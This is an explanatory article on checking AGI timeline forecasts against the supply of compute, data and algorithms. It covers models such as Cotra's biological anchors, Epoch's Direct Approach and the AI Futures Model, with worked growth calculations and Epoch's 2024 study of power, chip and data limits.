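# Using data, compute and algorithms to test whether AI progress could stall before AGI

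## The three inputs and what it means for one to run short

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples rather than following rules that engineers write by hand. Building one takes computing power, data to learn from, and algorithms, the procedures that turn the data into a working model. These three inputs are called the AI triad. Their supply has grown very fast since about 2010, and many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most human work, are based on the assumption that this growth will continue. A triad check tests that assumption. An analyst works out how much of each input a forecast requires, and for how long, then asks whether anyone can supply that much.

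### A policy idea that forecasters share

Ben Buchanan named the three inputs the AI triad in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The paper summarises how they fit together: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan wrote for policymakers, and on CSET's page for the paper he warns that officials who do not understand AI will be slow to see what it can do for them and will miss what it cannot yet do. He offered the triad as a framework for national security decisions, not for predicting dates. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which introduces an article in *Foreign Affairs*, applies the triad to rivalry between the United States and China. It also makes an early claim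 about shortage, that without fast processors, progress in AI "grinds to a halt". Buchanan later joined the Biden administration, and ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, still treats the American lead in compute (computing power) as a way to gain time.

Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long used the same division. Two years before his paper, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* listed algorithmic innovation, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress. Its researchers measured compute because the other two are hard to track, and they found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, cited the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the same trend could easily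 support the opposite conclusion.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) later collected better data for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. After 2010 it doubled about every six months. Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, had concluded that growth stalled after 2018, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the record holder of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attributed this to small samples and to mixing ordinary models with a separate group of very large corporate ones, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They had only 16 models in that group for their main estimate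 and were not confident in the split. Still, the disagreement illustrates how an input's growth can appear to halt because of which systems an analyst counts.

Researchers at CSET also concluded that cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty made the 3.4-month trend unsustainable. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, so they had good reason. But slower growth can still be fast. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that training compute for frontier models, the most advanced of their time, has more than quadrupled each year since 2010.

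In the TIME article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) used the three inputs to explain seventy years of AI progress and asked whether each would keep growing. He drew on Epoch, a research organisation directed by Jaime Sevilla, the lead author of the compute study. Sevilla expected companies to keep raising their spending until extra compute bought only slight improvements, after which compute would grow only as fast as its price fell. Epoch's researchers also predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. Sevilla did not think running out of text would stop progress, because he expected developers to find ways round the shortage.

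### What each input is

*Compute* is the arithmetic that a computer performs to train, run or experiment on AI systems. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. Henshall reports that training the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 neural network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, took around 700,000 operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵), about thirty quintillion times as many.

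*Data* is whatever the system learns from. The Perceptron learned from six examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. Researchers measure such text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. Data can also be something other than human writing. In its 2018 post, OpenAI counted interactive environments as data, and developers now also use synthetic data, which AI systems generate.

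*Algorithms* are the methods by which a system uses compute to learn from data. Better algorithms get the same result with less compute or data. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later methods needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of images. By 2019, they needed 44 times less. Many forecasters multiply such gains in algorithmic efficiency by the growth in physical compute to get a single figure, effective compute. But Hernandez and Brown measured only the reduction in compute needed for an existing ability. Their method doesn't count the value of an algorithm that makes something possible for the first time, such as the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and opened the way to modern language models.

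AI development also depends on money, electricity and skilled researchers. In a triad check, these count as things needed to supply the three inputs, not as separate inputs. Chips cost money and use power, and new algorithms have so far come mostly from people.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers use the inputs differently at different stages of a model's life, so a shortage that causes problems at one stage may hardly matter at another.

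Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model does most of its learning. The model predicts the next word in passage after passage of text, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters each time to improve the prediction. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. Adding parameters or text requires more compute. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that since 2010 parameters have grown 2.4 times a year and data 2.6 times, alongside the fourfold growth in compute. Developers paid for this growth because of scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past results, that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. These formulas do not guarantee that the next, larger model will be more useful. The most likely shortages during pretraining are of good text and of compute to process it.

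In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Since 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have relied on it heavily to teach language models to work through problems in steps. The data consists of training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring attempts. The model writes its own attempts, which uses compute but no further human text. Ways of scoring those attempts can still run short. A computer can check a sum or run code in moments, but nobody has a quick and reliable test of whether a lesson taught a student well. Hobbs and colleagues therefore expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics, and they note that gains from this training appear to carry over to other work less well than gains from pretraining.

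Inference is the running of a finished model. It used to matter mainly as an expense, but it has become another way to raise performance, because models trained to reason in steps often do better when they use more compute on a question. Inference requires no new training data, but it uses chips every time someone runs the model, and those chips can't be used to train a successor at the same time. Better algorithms also make inference cheaper. By one estimate that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. A forecaster who counts only training compute will miss both a source of progress and a competing use of chips.

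### Which AGI?

AGI has no generally accepted definition. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse quotes OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or whether it includes jobs like plumbing and nursing or only work done at a computer. The OECD instead uses scales for nine abilities, on which level 5 is human performance. Two of them, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern action in the physical world. Some forecasters focus on an earlier milestone, the automation of AI research, because they think automated researchers working at great speed would soon overcome any remaining obstacles to AGI.

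The choice of AGI definition affects the result of a check. Hobbs and colleagues compare the lengths of task that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the same task takes a person. In their data, this length doubled about every 3 months for competition mathematics and every 20 months for autonomous driving. They also list a lack of high-quality data among the obstacles to general-purpose robots. A forecaster might therefore find enough data for an AGI that works only on a computer but too little for one that must also repair a roof. Anyone checking a forecast has to fix the definition beforehand, using the forecaster's own. If the forecaster left it vague, the checker should write down a precise version and say so.

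### Bottleneck, slowdown, stall

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress even while the others keep growing. Suppose a developer plans to quadruple compute and multiply data by 2.6 each year, as in the past. After three years, the developer would need 64 times the original compute and nearly 18 times the data. If the chips arrive but the stock of usable data grows by only 10% a year, the developer will have only a third more data than at the start, and data is the bottleneck. How much this slows progress depends on whether extra compute or better algorithms can make up for the missing data.

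If the other two inputs can partly make up for the shortage, the result is a slowdown, meaning progress continues at a lower rate. If they cannot, the result may be a stall, meaning progress stays near zero for years. Many people use these terms loosely, and official scenarios also differ in whether they separate them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has trajectories in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, but no separate one for a stall. Hobbs and colleagues define the two separately and quantify each. In their slowdown, each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the one before. In their stall, task length doubles once more and then stops increasing.

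In this example, a system starts with a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doubles every seven months at first, the pace that Hobbs and colleagues use for software engineering. The starting figures come from 2025 and are only meant to show the shapes of the curves.

| Time horizon | Progress continues | Slowdown | Stall |
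|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 8 hours | 14 months | 16 months | – |
| 16 hours | 21 months | 28 months | – |
| 32 hours | 28 months | 43 months | – |

After four years, the horizon would be about 230 hours with continued progress, 38 hours with the slowdown and 4 hours with the stall. A slowdown delays AGI, while a stall prevents it until something changes. Yet all three paths are the same for the first seven months, and at 14 months the slowdown is only about two months behind continued progress. The recent trend in capabilities therefore gives little indication of which path progress will follow, which is the main reason to look at the inputs as well.

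Hobbs and colleagues offer a historical parallel for each case. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at around 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Researchers discovered new antibiotics quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly as they ran out of easy ones to find. The aircraft example also shows a limit of the triad check. Manufacturers could have bought more fuel and bigger engines, but the extra speed was not worth the cost. AI could stall in the same way if every input were plentiful but larger models were no longer much more capable.

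Still, arguments about when AGI will arrive often depend on supply. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a common view that AGI will come either before 2030 or much later, because developers probably cannot keep expanding at the current rate beyond that point. On this view, a $1 trillion computing cluster may be close to the most the American economy could sustain. Testing a forecast based on this reasoning, or on the opposite assumption that growth will continue, means finding out how much compute, data and algorithmic progress the forecast requires, and until what year, and then whether each can be supplied for that long.

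## What a forecasting model assumes about each input

Some forecasting models make it easier than others to find out what a forecast requires of each input. Some forecasters state the growth rates they assume. Others extend a trend in what AI systems can do, so an analyst has to work out how fast the inputs were growing while the trend held. If a model leaves out an input, the forecaster has in effect assumed there will be enough of it.

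Four well-known forecasting models make quite different assumptions about each input. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors and Epoch's Direct Approach estimate how much compute it takes to train AGI and when a developer will have that much. The extrapolation of METR's time horizons and the AI Futures Model start from measured AI abilities instead.

### Estimating how much compute AGI requires

In 2020, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra published a report forecasting when developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. *Biological Anchors*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, outlines her method. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a neural network that performs as much. She assumed that better algorithms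 would reduce this amount each year, while falling prices and rising budgets would increase the amount a developer could afford. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible in the year when a developer can afford the compute required.

Nobody knew how much computation training would require, so Cotra made several estimates and weighted them. Some differed in how far ahead the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme counted all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history, since evolution had used that much to produce the human brain.

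Alexander's later retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes Cotra's list of the four main components of her model: the compute requirement, algorithmic progress, the price of compute and spending on it. The list covers compute and algorithms but not data, so anyone who uses the model has to assume that a developer who can afford the training compute will also find enough training data.

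Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and GATE, a later model from Epoch, estimate the compute requirement in the same way but let AI speed up its own development. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided research and development into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, algorithms improve faster. This brings the forecast date forward, but the forecast must also account for the compute used to run AI researchers and their experiments, as well as for training.

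The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch proposed in 2023, estimates the requirement from language models themselves, without comparing them to brains. Some of a language model's prediction error would remain at any size, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks as developers add compute, and its size determines how easily a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. Suppose this reducible error is 0.01 per token, measured in natural-logarithm units. An ideal judge then gains 0.01 units of evidence per token on average. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units, so the judge must read about 220 tokens. If more compute cuts the reducible error to 0.001, the judge must read about 2,200.

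Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned in the opposite direction. They chose a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper, and used a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to train a model whose writing a human judge could not reliably tell from an expert's over that length. They assumed that such a model could do the expert's work. They treated the result as an upper bound, because developers might reach the same ability with less compute. Projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress then give a date, much as in Cotra's model. This forecast also assumes that enough text exists. In the scaling law they used, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, a hundredfold increase in compute goes with roughly ten times as much text.

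### Extrapolating what AI systems can do

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A forecaster can extend the trend in these horizons until it reaches the task length chosen as the milestone. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months since. By September 2026, the best models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is nearly six more doublings, so at the recent pace AI would manage month-long tasks in 2028.

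This calculation contains no term for compute, data or algorithms. Anyone who uses it assumes that all three will keep growing as they did before. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's own version also leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research, and the possibility that doublings become easier or harder as tasks get longer. To find out how much input growth the forecast requires, an analyst has to look at how fast the inputs grew during the years of the trend.

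The choice of period makes a big difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suspects that the doublings got faster in 2024 because companies began to scale up reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had used only a small part of their training compute, so they could increase it very quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that it now takes up most of that compute, so it can no longer grow faster than the total. An analyst who extends the four-month doubling time is therefore assuming that some other source of improvement will replace this one-time increase.

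The AI Futures Project's model includes what the simple extrapolation leaves out. It predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, beginning with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. In the original version, METR's trend determines how much effective compute this milestone requires. The model then simulates how the company reaches that amount. Researchers and AI coders use compute to run experiments, and what they learn makes training more efficient. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing which experiments to run, so research speeds up. But the model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more research than the last. The AI Futures Project runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, which gives a range of dates.

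Compute and human researchers are explicit inputs, and the modellers expect growth in both to slow. Their previous model, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, if horizons grew at an accelerating rate. The new model gave December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of the five added years, and counting the compute that experiments use accounts for about another. A lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding added two years, and other revised figures added the remaining year.

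The model doesn't project data separately, but treats any progress in data as proportional to algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, thinks that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if AI developers can't rely fully on synthetic data. He moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason and partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

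Much of the model's detail matters little. A much smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) supports broadly the same conclusions. The main remaining uncertainty about an input is how to measure algorithmic progress. The other main uncertainty is how a rise in effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks.

### What changed in 2026

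The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. As of August, it had not updated its projections for compute and staff since December 2025, so the revisions up to then came from other changes. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time and reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

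In August, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to METR's trend for setting the compute requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster the company's engineers work with AI than without it. A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

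Kokotajlo took some confidence from time horizons, revenue and uplift all leading to similar dates. But the full model uses the same projections for compute and staff whichever method sets the requirement, and it never limits data separately, so the agreement is not evidence that the inputs will be available. The group also said that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If governments deliberately slowed AI down, a later arrival of AGI would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

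The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance for 2027 at under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that these forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that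 the overestimate is growing.

The inputs a forecast depends on are easier to supply when its date is nearer. A forecast for 2027 depends on another year or so of growth in those inputs, while Cotra's required about three decades. A shortage of chips or electricity around 2030 would not undermine a forecast for 2027, but it would affect what happens if that forecast turns out to be wrong.

| Model | How it gives a date | Explicit inputs | Kept on trend | Assumed plentiful |
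|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compares the compute needed to train a brain-like network with what a developer can afford | Compute, algorithms | Price of compute, algorithmic efficiency | Data |
| Direct Approach | Compares the compute needed to write like an expert with what a developer can afford | Compute, algorithms | Spending, hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency | Text to match the compute |
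| Time-horizon extrapolation | Extends the trend in task length to a chosen length | None | All three inputs, implicitly | Whatever the past trend used |
| AI Futures Model | Simulates research until effective compute reaches a required level | Compute and researchers, which together determine algorithmic progress | Data, in proportion to algorithmic progress | Data, in that no separate limit applies |

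None of the four models separately forecasts the supply of data, partly because researchers often count better data as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given ability, through better algorithms or better data, and calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer. A forecaster who expects efficiency to triple every year may therefore be assuming a supply of better data without saying so. An analyst needs to know where the measured gains came from to tell which input the forecast depends on.

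### How long a rise in effective compute takes

With growth rates for compute and algorithms in hand, an analyst can calculate how much a date depends on each. Let *c* be the factor by which training compute grows each year, and *a* the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows. Effective compute is the product of the two, so after *t* years it has grown by a factor of (*c* × *a*)^*t*. If the forecast needs an *R*-fold rise, setting this equal to *R* and taking logarithms gives:

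*t* = ln *R* / ln(*c* × *a*)

According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown about fourfold and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. The article projects that by around 2028 a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For that increase, the formula gives ln 300,000 / ln 12 = 12.61 / 2.48 ≈ 5.1 years, which is spring 2028 if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

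| Case | *c* | *a* | Years for a 300,000-fold rise | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 4 | 3 | 5.1 | Spring 2028 |
| Compute triples each year | 3 | 3 | 5.7 | End of 2028 |
| Compute doubles each year | 2 | 3 | 7.0 | Early 2030 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 4 | 1 | 9.1 | Spring 2032 |
| Compute stops growing | 1 | 3 | 11.5 | Autumn 2034 |

Even if compute stopped growing, the rise would still happen, about six years late. On these figures, compute contributes 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale and algorithms contribute the other 44%, so if either stopped growing, the rise would take roughly twice as long. Effective compute would stop rising only if both stopped growing, so a shortage of one input produces what the previous section calls a slowdown rather than a stall.

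This holds only if the inputs are independent, and they probably aren't. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. If compute stopped growing and that cut algorithmic gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the same rise would take 31 years.

When growth slows also matters. 80,000 Hours thinks that limits on chip production could reduce the growth of compute to about 1.5-fold a year from 2029. If compute grew at that rate from the beginning, with the growth rate of algorithms unchanged, the 300,000-fold rise in effective compute would take 8.4 years. If compute instead quadrupled each year for the first three years, effective compute would grow 1,728-fold in that time, and the whole rise would take 6.4 years. For each input, the analyst therefore needs to record both the growth rate and the year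 in which the forecast stops depending on that input.

An error in the requirement often has less effect than an error in the growth rates. If AGI needed ten times more effective compute than the forecaster thought, twelvefold annual growth would cover the difference in 11 months. If compute had stopped growing, algorithmic progress alone would take just over two years. The growth rates are also uncertain, especially *a*. Threefold a year is a common estimate for pretraining, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing ability by 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

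The formula has no term for data, so an analyst who tested only *c* and *a* would miss that the forecast also depends on data. Fourfold annual growth multiplies physical compute by more than 1,100 over 5.1 years, and the developer needs data to use it on. If training data kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the historical pace that Hobbs and colleagues report, the developer would need nearly 130 times as much as at the start. Reinforcement learning would replace part of that text with training environments.

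### Why a triad check is not a forecast

The example gives a date for a 300,000-fold rise in effective compute, not for AGI. The 300,000 figure comes from the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was far more capable, so another rise of the same size may well bring large gains, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for AGI. A triad check takes this threshold from the forecast and can't test it. It also doesn't assign probabilities to its results, which are 5.1 years or 11.5 years depending on the growth rates.

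Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2035 and assumes that compute will quadruple every year until then, but an analyst finds that manufacturers can't make enough chips to sustain that growth after 2029. The forecast then depends on compute that nobody can supply. AGI could still arrive by 2035 if the forecaster overestimated how much compute it needs, or if a better algorithm reduces that amount. The analyst can put the achievable growth rate into the forecaster's model and see how far the date moves. The new date still depends on the model's other assumptions, including how much compute AGI needs.

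A forecast that passes this check could still be wrong for reasons other than a shortage of inputs. Naam's criticism of time horizons, for instance, is about whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real work, so it would be just as strong if chips, data and new algorithms were all abundant. AI progress could also stall as passenger aircraft did, for reasons unrelated to supply.

Looking only for shortages also misses forecasts that assume too little growth in an input. Biological anchors made this mistake, which moved its forecast dates by a decade or more.

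### How one parameter moved the dates in biological anchors

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050 (the AI Futures Project gives 2050, and Alexander gives 2053). Davidson's version, which accounted for AI speeding up research, moved the date about ten years earlier. By 2026, most of the forecasts under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Alexander tried to explain the difference in his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which used Epoch's measurements since 2020 and its projections for the next few years.

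Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure was 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson's estimates for spending and the price of compute were close. They had left out the increasing length of training runs, which added a little to growth. Their biggest error was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when it had improved by 200%, or threefold.

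Cotra warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was the study by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, a gain of nearly 70% a year. She adjusted that rate downwards because researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test like image recognition, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. An improvement of 30% a year means halving the compute about every 32 months, half the speed that Hernandez and Brown had measured. Alexander explains that later research supported an upward adjustment instead. Measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and it is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Matching AlexNet was by then an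 easy task compared with building the most advanced models.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude, so let *R* be 10¹² in the formula. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the rise takes 22 years. Changing only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3 to 3.0, shortens it to 13 years, and making all of Crox's corrections shortens it to 12. The formula is much cruder than Cotra's model and doesn't reproduce her date, but it shows that most of the error came from the algorithmic rate, which accounts for between eight and nine years of the ten-year difference. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The AI Futures Project likewise reports that updated versions of that model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

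An analyst who used the triad in 2020 to look only for shortages would have accepted Cotra's assumption about algorithms, since researchers could plainly manage 30% a year. To find the error, the analyst would have had to check whether the assumed rate was too low as well as too high, and notice how little evidence there was. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came close to doing this at the time. His main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing, a dependence that has mattered less than he expected. But he added, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast came from a single paper on image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

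Alexander defends the model by arguing that nearly everything else in it held up. Progress since 2020 has come largely from compute, researchers have been able to express algorithmic improvements as a multiple of compute, and the scaling laws have mostly held. He thinks the strange range of anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and left an average near the most plausible one. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new kind of AI would make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander thinks this hasn't happened so far. Correcting two growth rates, for physical compute and for algorithms, would have given a 2020 forecast that still looked good six years later.

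*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects this, arguing that estimating the compute required for AGI is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo has praised her model, but when he built on it he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the requirement. This is a serious objection, and the corrected date doesn't answer it. We now have six years of measurements of the growth rates but none of the threshold, because nobody has built AGI yet. The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with other current forecasts, but those could be wrong too.

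A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered a less charitable explanation of the error: social pressure may have determined which dates seemed respectable, and if Cotra had used a higher rate for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. She evidently had other numbers she could have changed, because when she later shortened her timelines to 2040, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. A reply that appears to come from Alexander says she had little freedom over the number that mattered most, because only one usable study existed. He thought her date would have been far too late even if she had adjusted the study's result upwards. The formula partly supports him. The twelve orders of magnitude take 22 years at Cotra's rate, 18 at the unadjusted rate from Hernandez and Brown, and 13 at the corrected rate.

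Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a more practical criticism. He argued that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency where she could have used a range. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. If she had entered a range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithms, the time needed to cover twelve orders of magnitude would have ranged from 22 years down to 13, and readers would have seen how much the date depended on the number she had studied least.

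## Testing compute: chips, electricity, money and time

Forecasts based on compute often assume that the amount used in the largest training runs will keep growing about fourfold a year. Testing this assumption starts with splitting the growth into parts, because each part has its own limit. A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the calculations each chip completes per second and by the length of the run in seconds. The number of chips depends on how many exist and what fraction of them one developer uses for the run.

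According to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from the same year, for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, then Nvidia's best AI chip. An H100 can complete about 10¹⁵ calculations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. The run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the chips must have averaged about 40% of that speed. Analysts also use the H100 as a unit, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

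Because the parts multiply, their annual growth factors do too. Epoch's researchers expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and the speed of new chips by 44%. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year. This gives 2.2-fold annual growth at the low end (1.3 × 1.44 × 1.2) and 3.5-fold at the high end (2.0 × 1.44 × 1.2). To reach fourfold growth, developers also have to use a larger share of the world's chips for a single run, or find a one-off gain such as calculating with less precise numbers.

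Some of these parts can't grow for long. Nobody can use more than 100% of the world's chips, and Epoch doubted that developers would train a model for more than a year, because better methods would appear in the meantime. If training runs lengthened by 20% a year from Llama 3.1's 72 days, they would reach six months in 2029 and nine months in 2031. If they then stopped getting longer, fourfold annual growth in compute would fall to 3.3-fold unless something else made up the difference.

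### Epoch's 2024 study

Epoch's researchers asked whether training compute could continue to grow fourfold a year until 2030. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years at that rate would bring that to 2 × 10²⁹. They looked at four constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delays within a training run). They estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data a single developer could obtain by 2030, and the largest run that each of the four constraints would allow. They gave every uncertain quantity a range and repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

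| Constraint | What one developer might obtain by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

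"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 Epoch AI report, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Electricity was likely to become the limit first, followed by chips. The report didn't try to settle whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the chips.

Latency, the least familiar of the four constraints, limits the size of the training run a developer can complete in a fixed time, however many chips it has. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text, so it has to process the batches in order. Larger models need more time per batch, and beyond a certain size, bigger batches bring little benefit. But even the low estimate of this limit is 15 times larger than the run Epoch was testing.

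The electricity calculation started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's. Epoch expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much work per watt, switching to 8-bit numbers would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power required 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts.

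Epoch estimated that the capacity of American data centres could grow from 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might have a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run. That would give the run 8 GW, more than the 6 GW required.

The margin depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. Epoch got its total capacity of 90 GW by assuming growth of 15% a year. At 10%, the bottom of the range Epoch thought achievable, the total would be about 71 GW, which would leave 11 GW for AI and about 3 GW for the largest run, half of what it needs. But Epoch also assumed that AI would get only what other users left, and noted that cloud companies might give AI more if it earned more.

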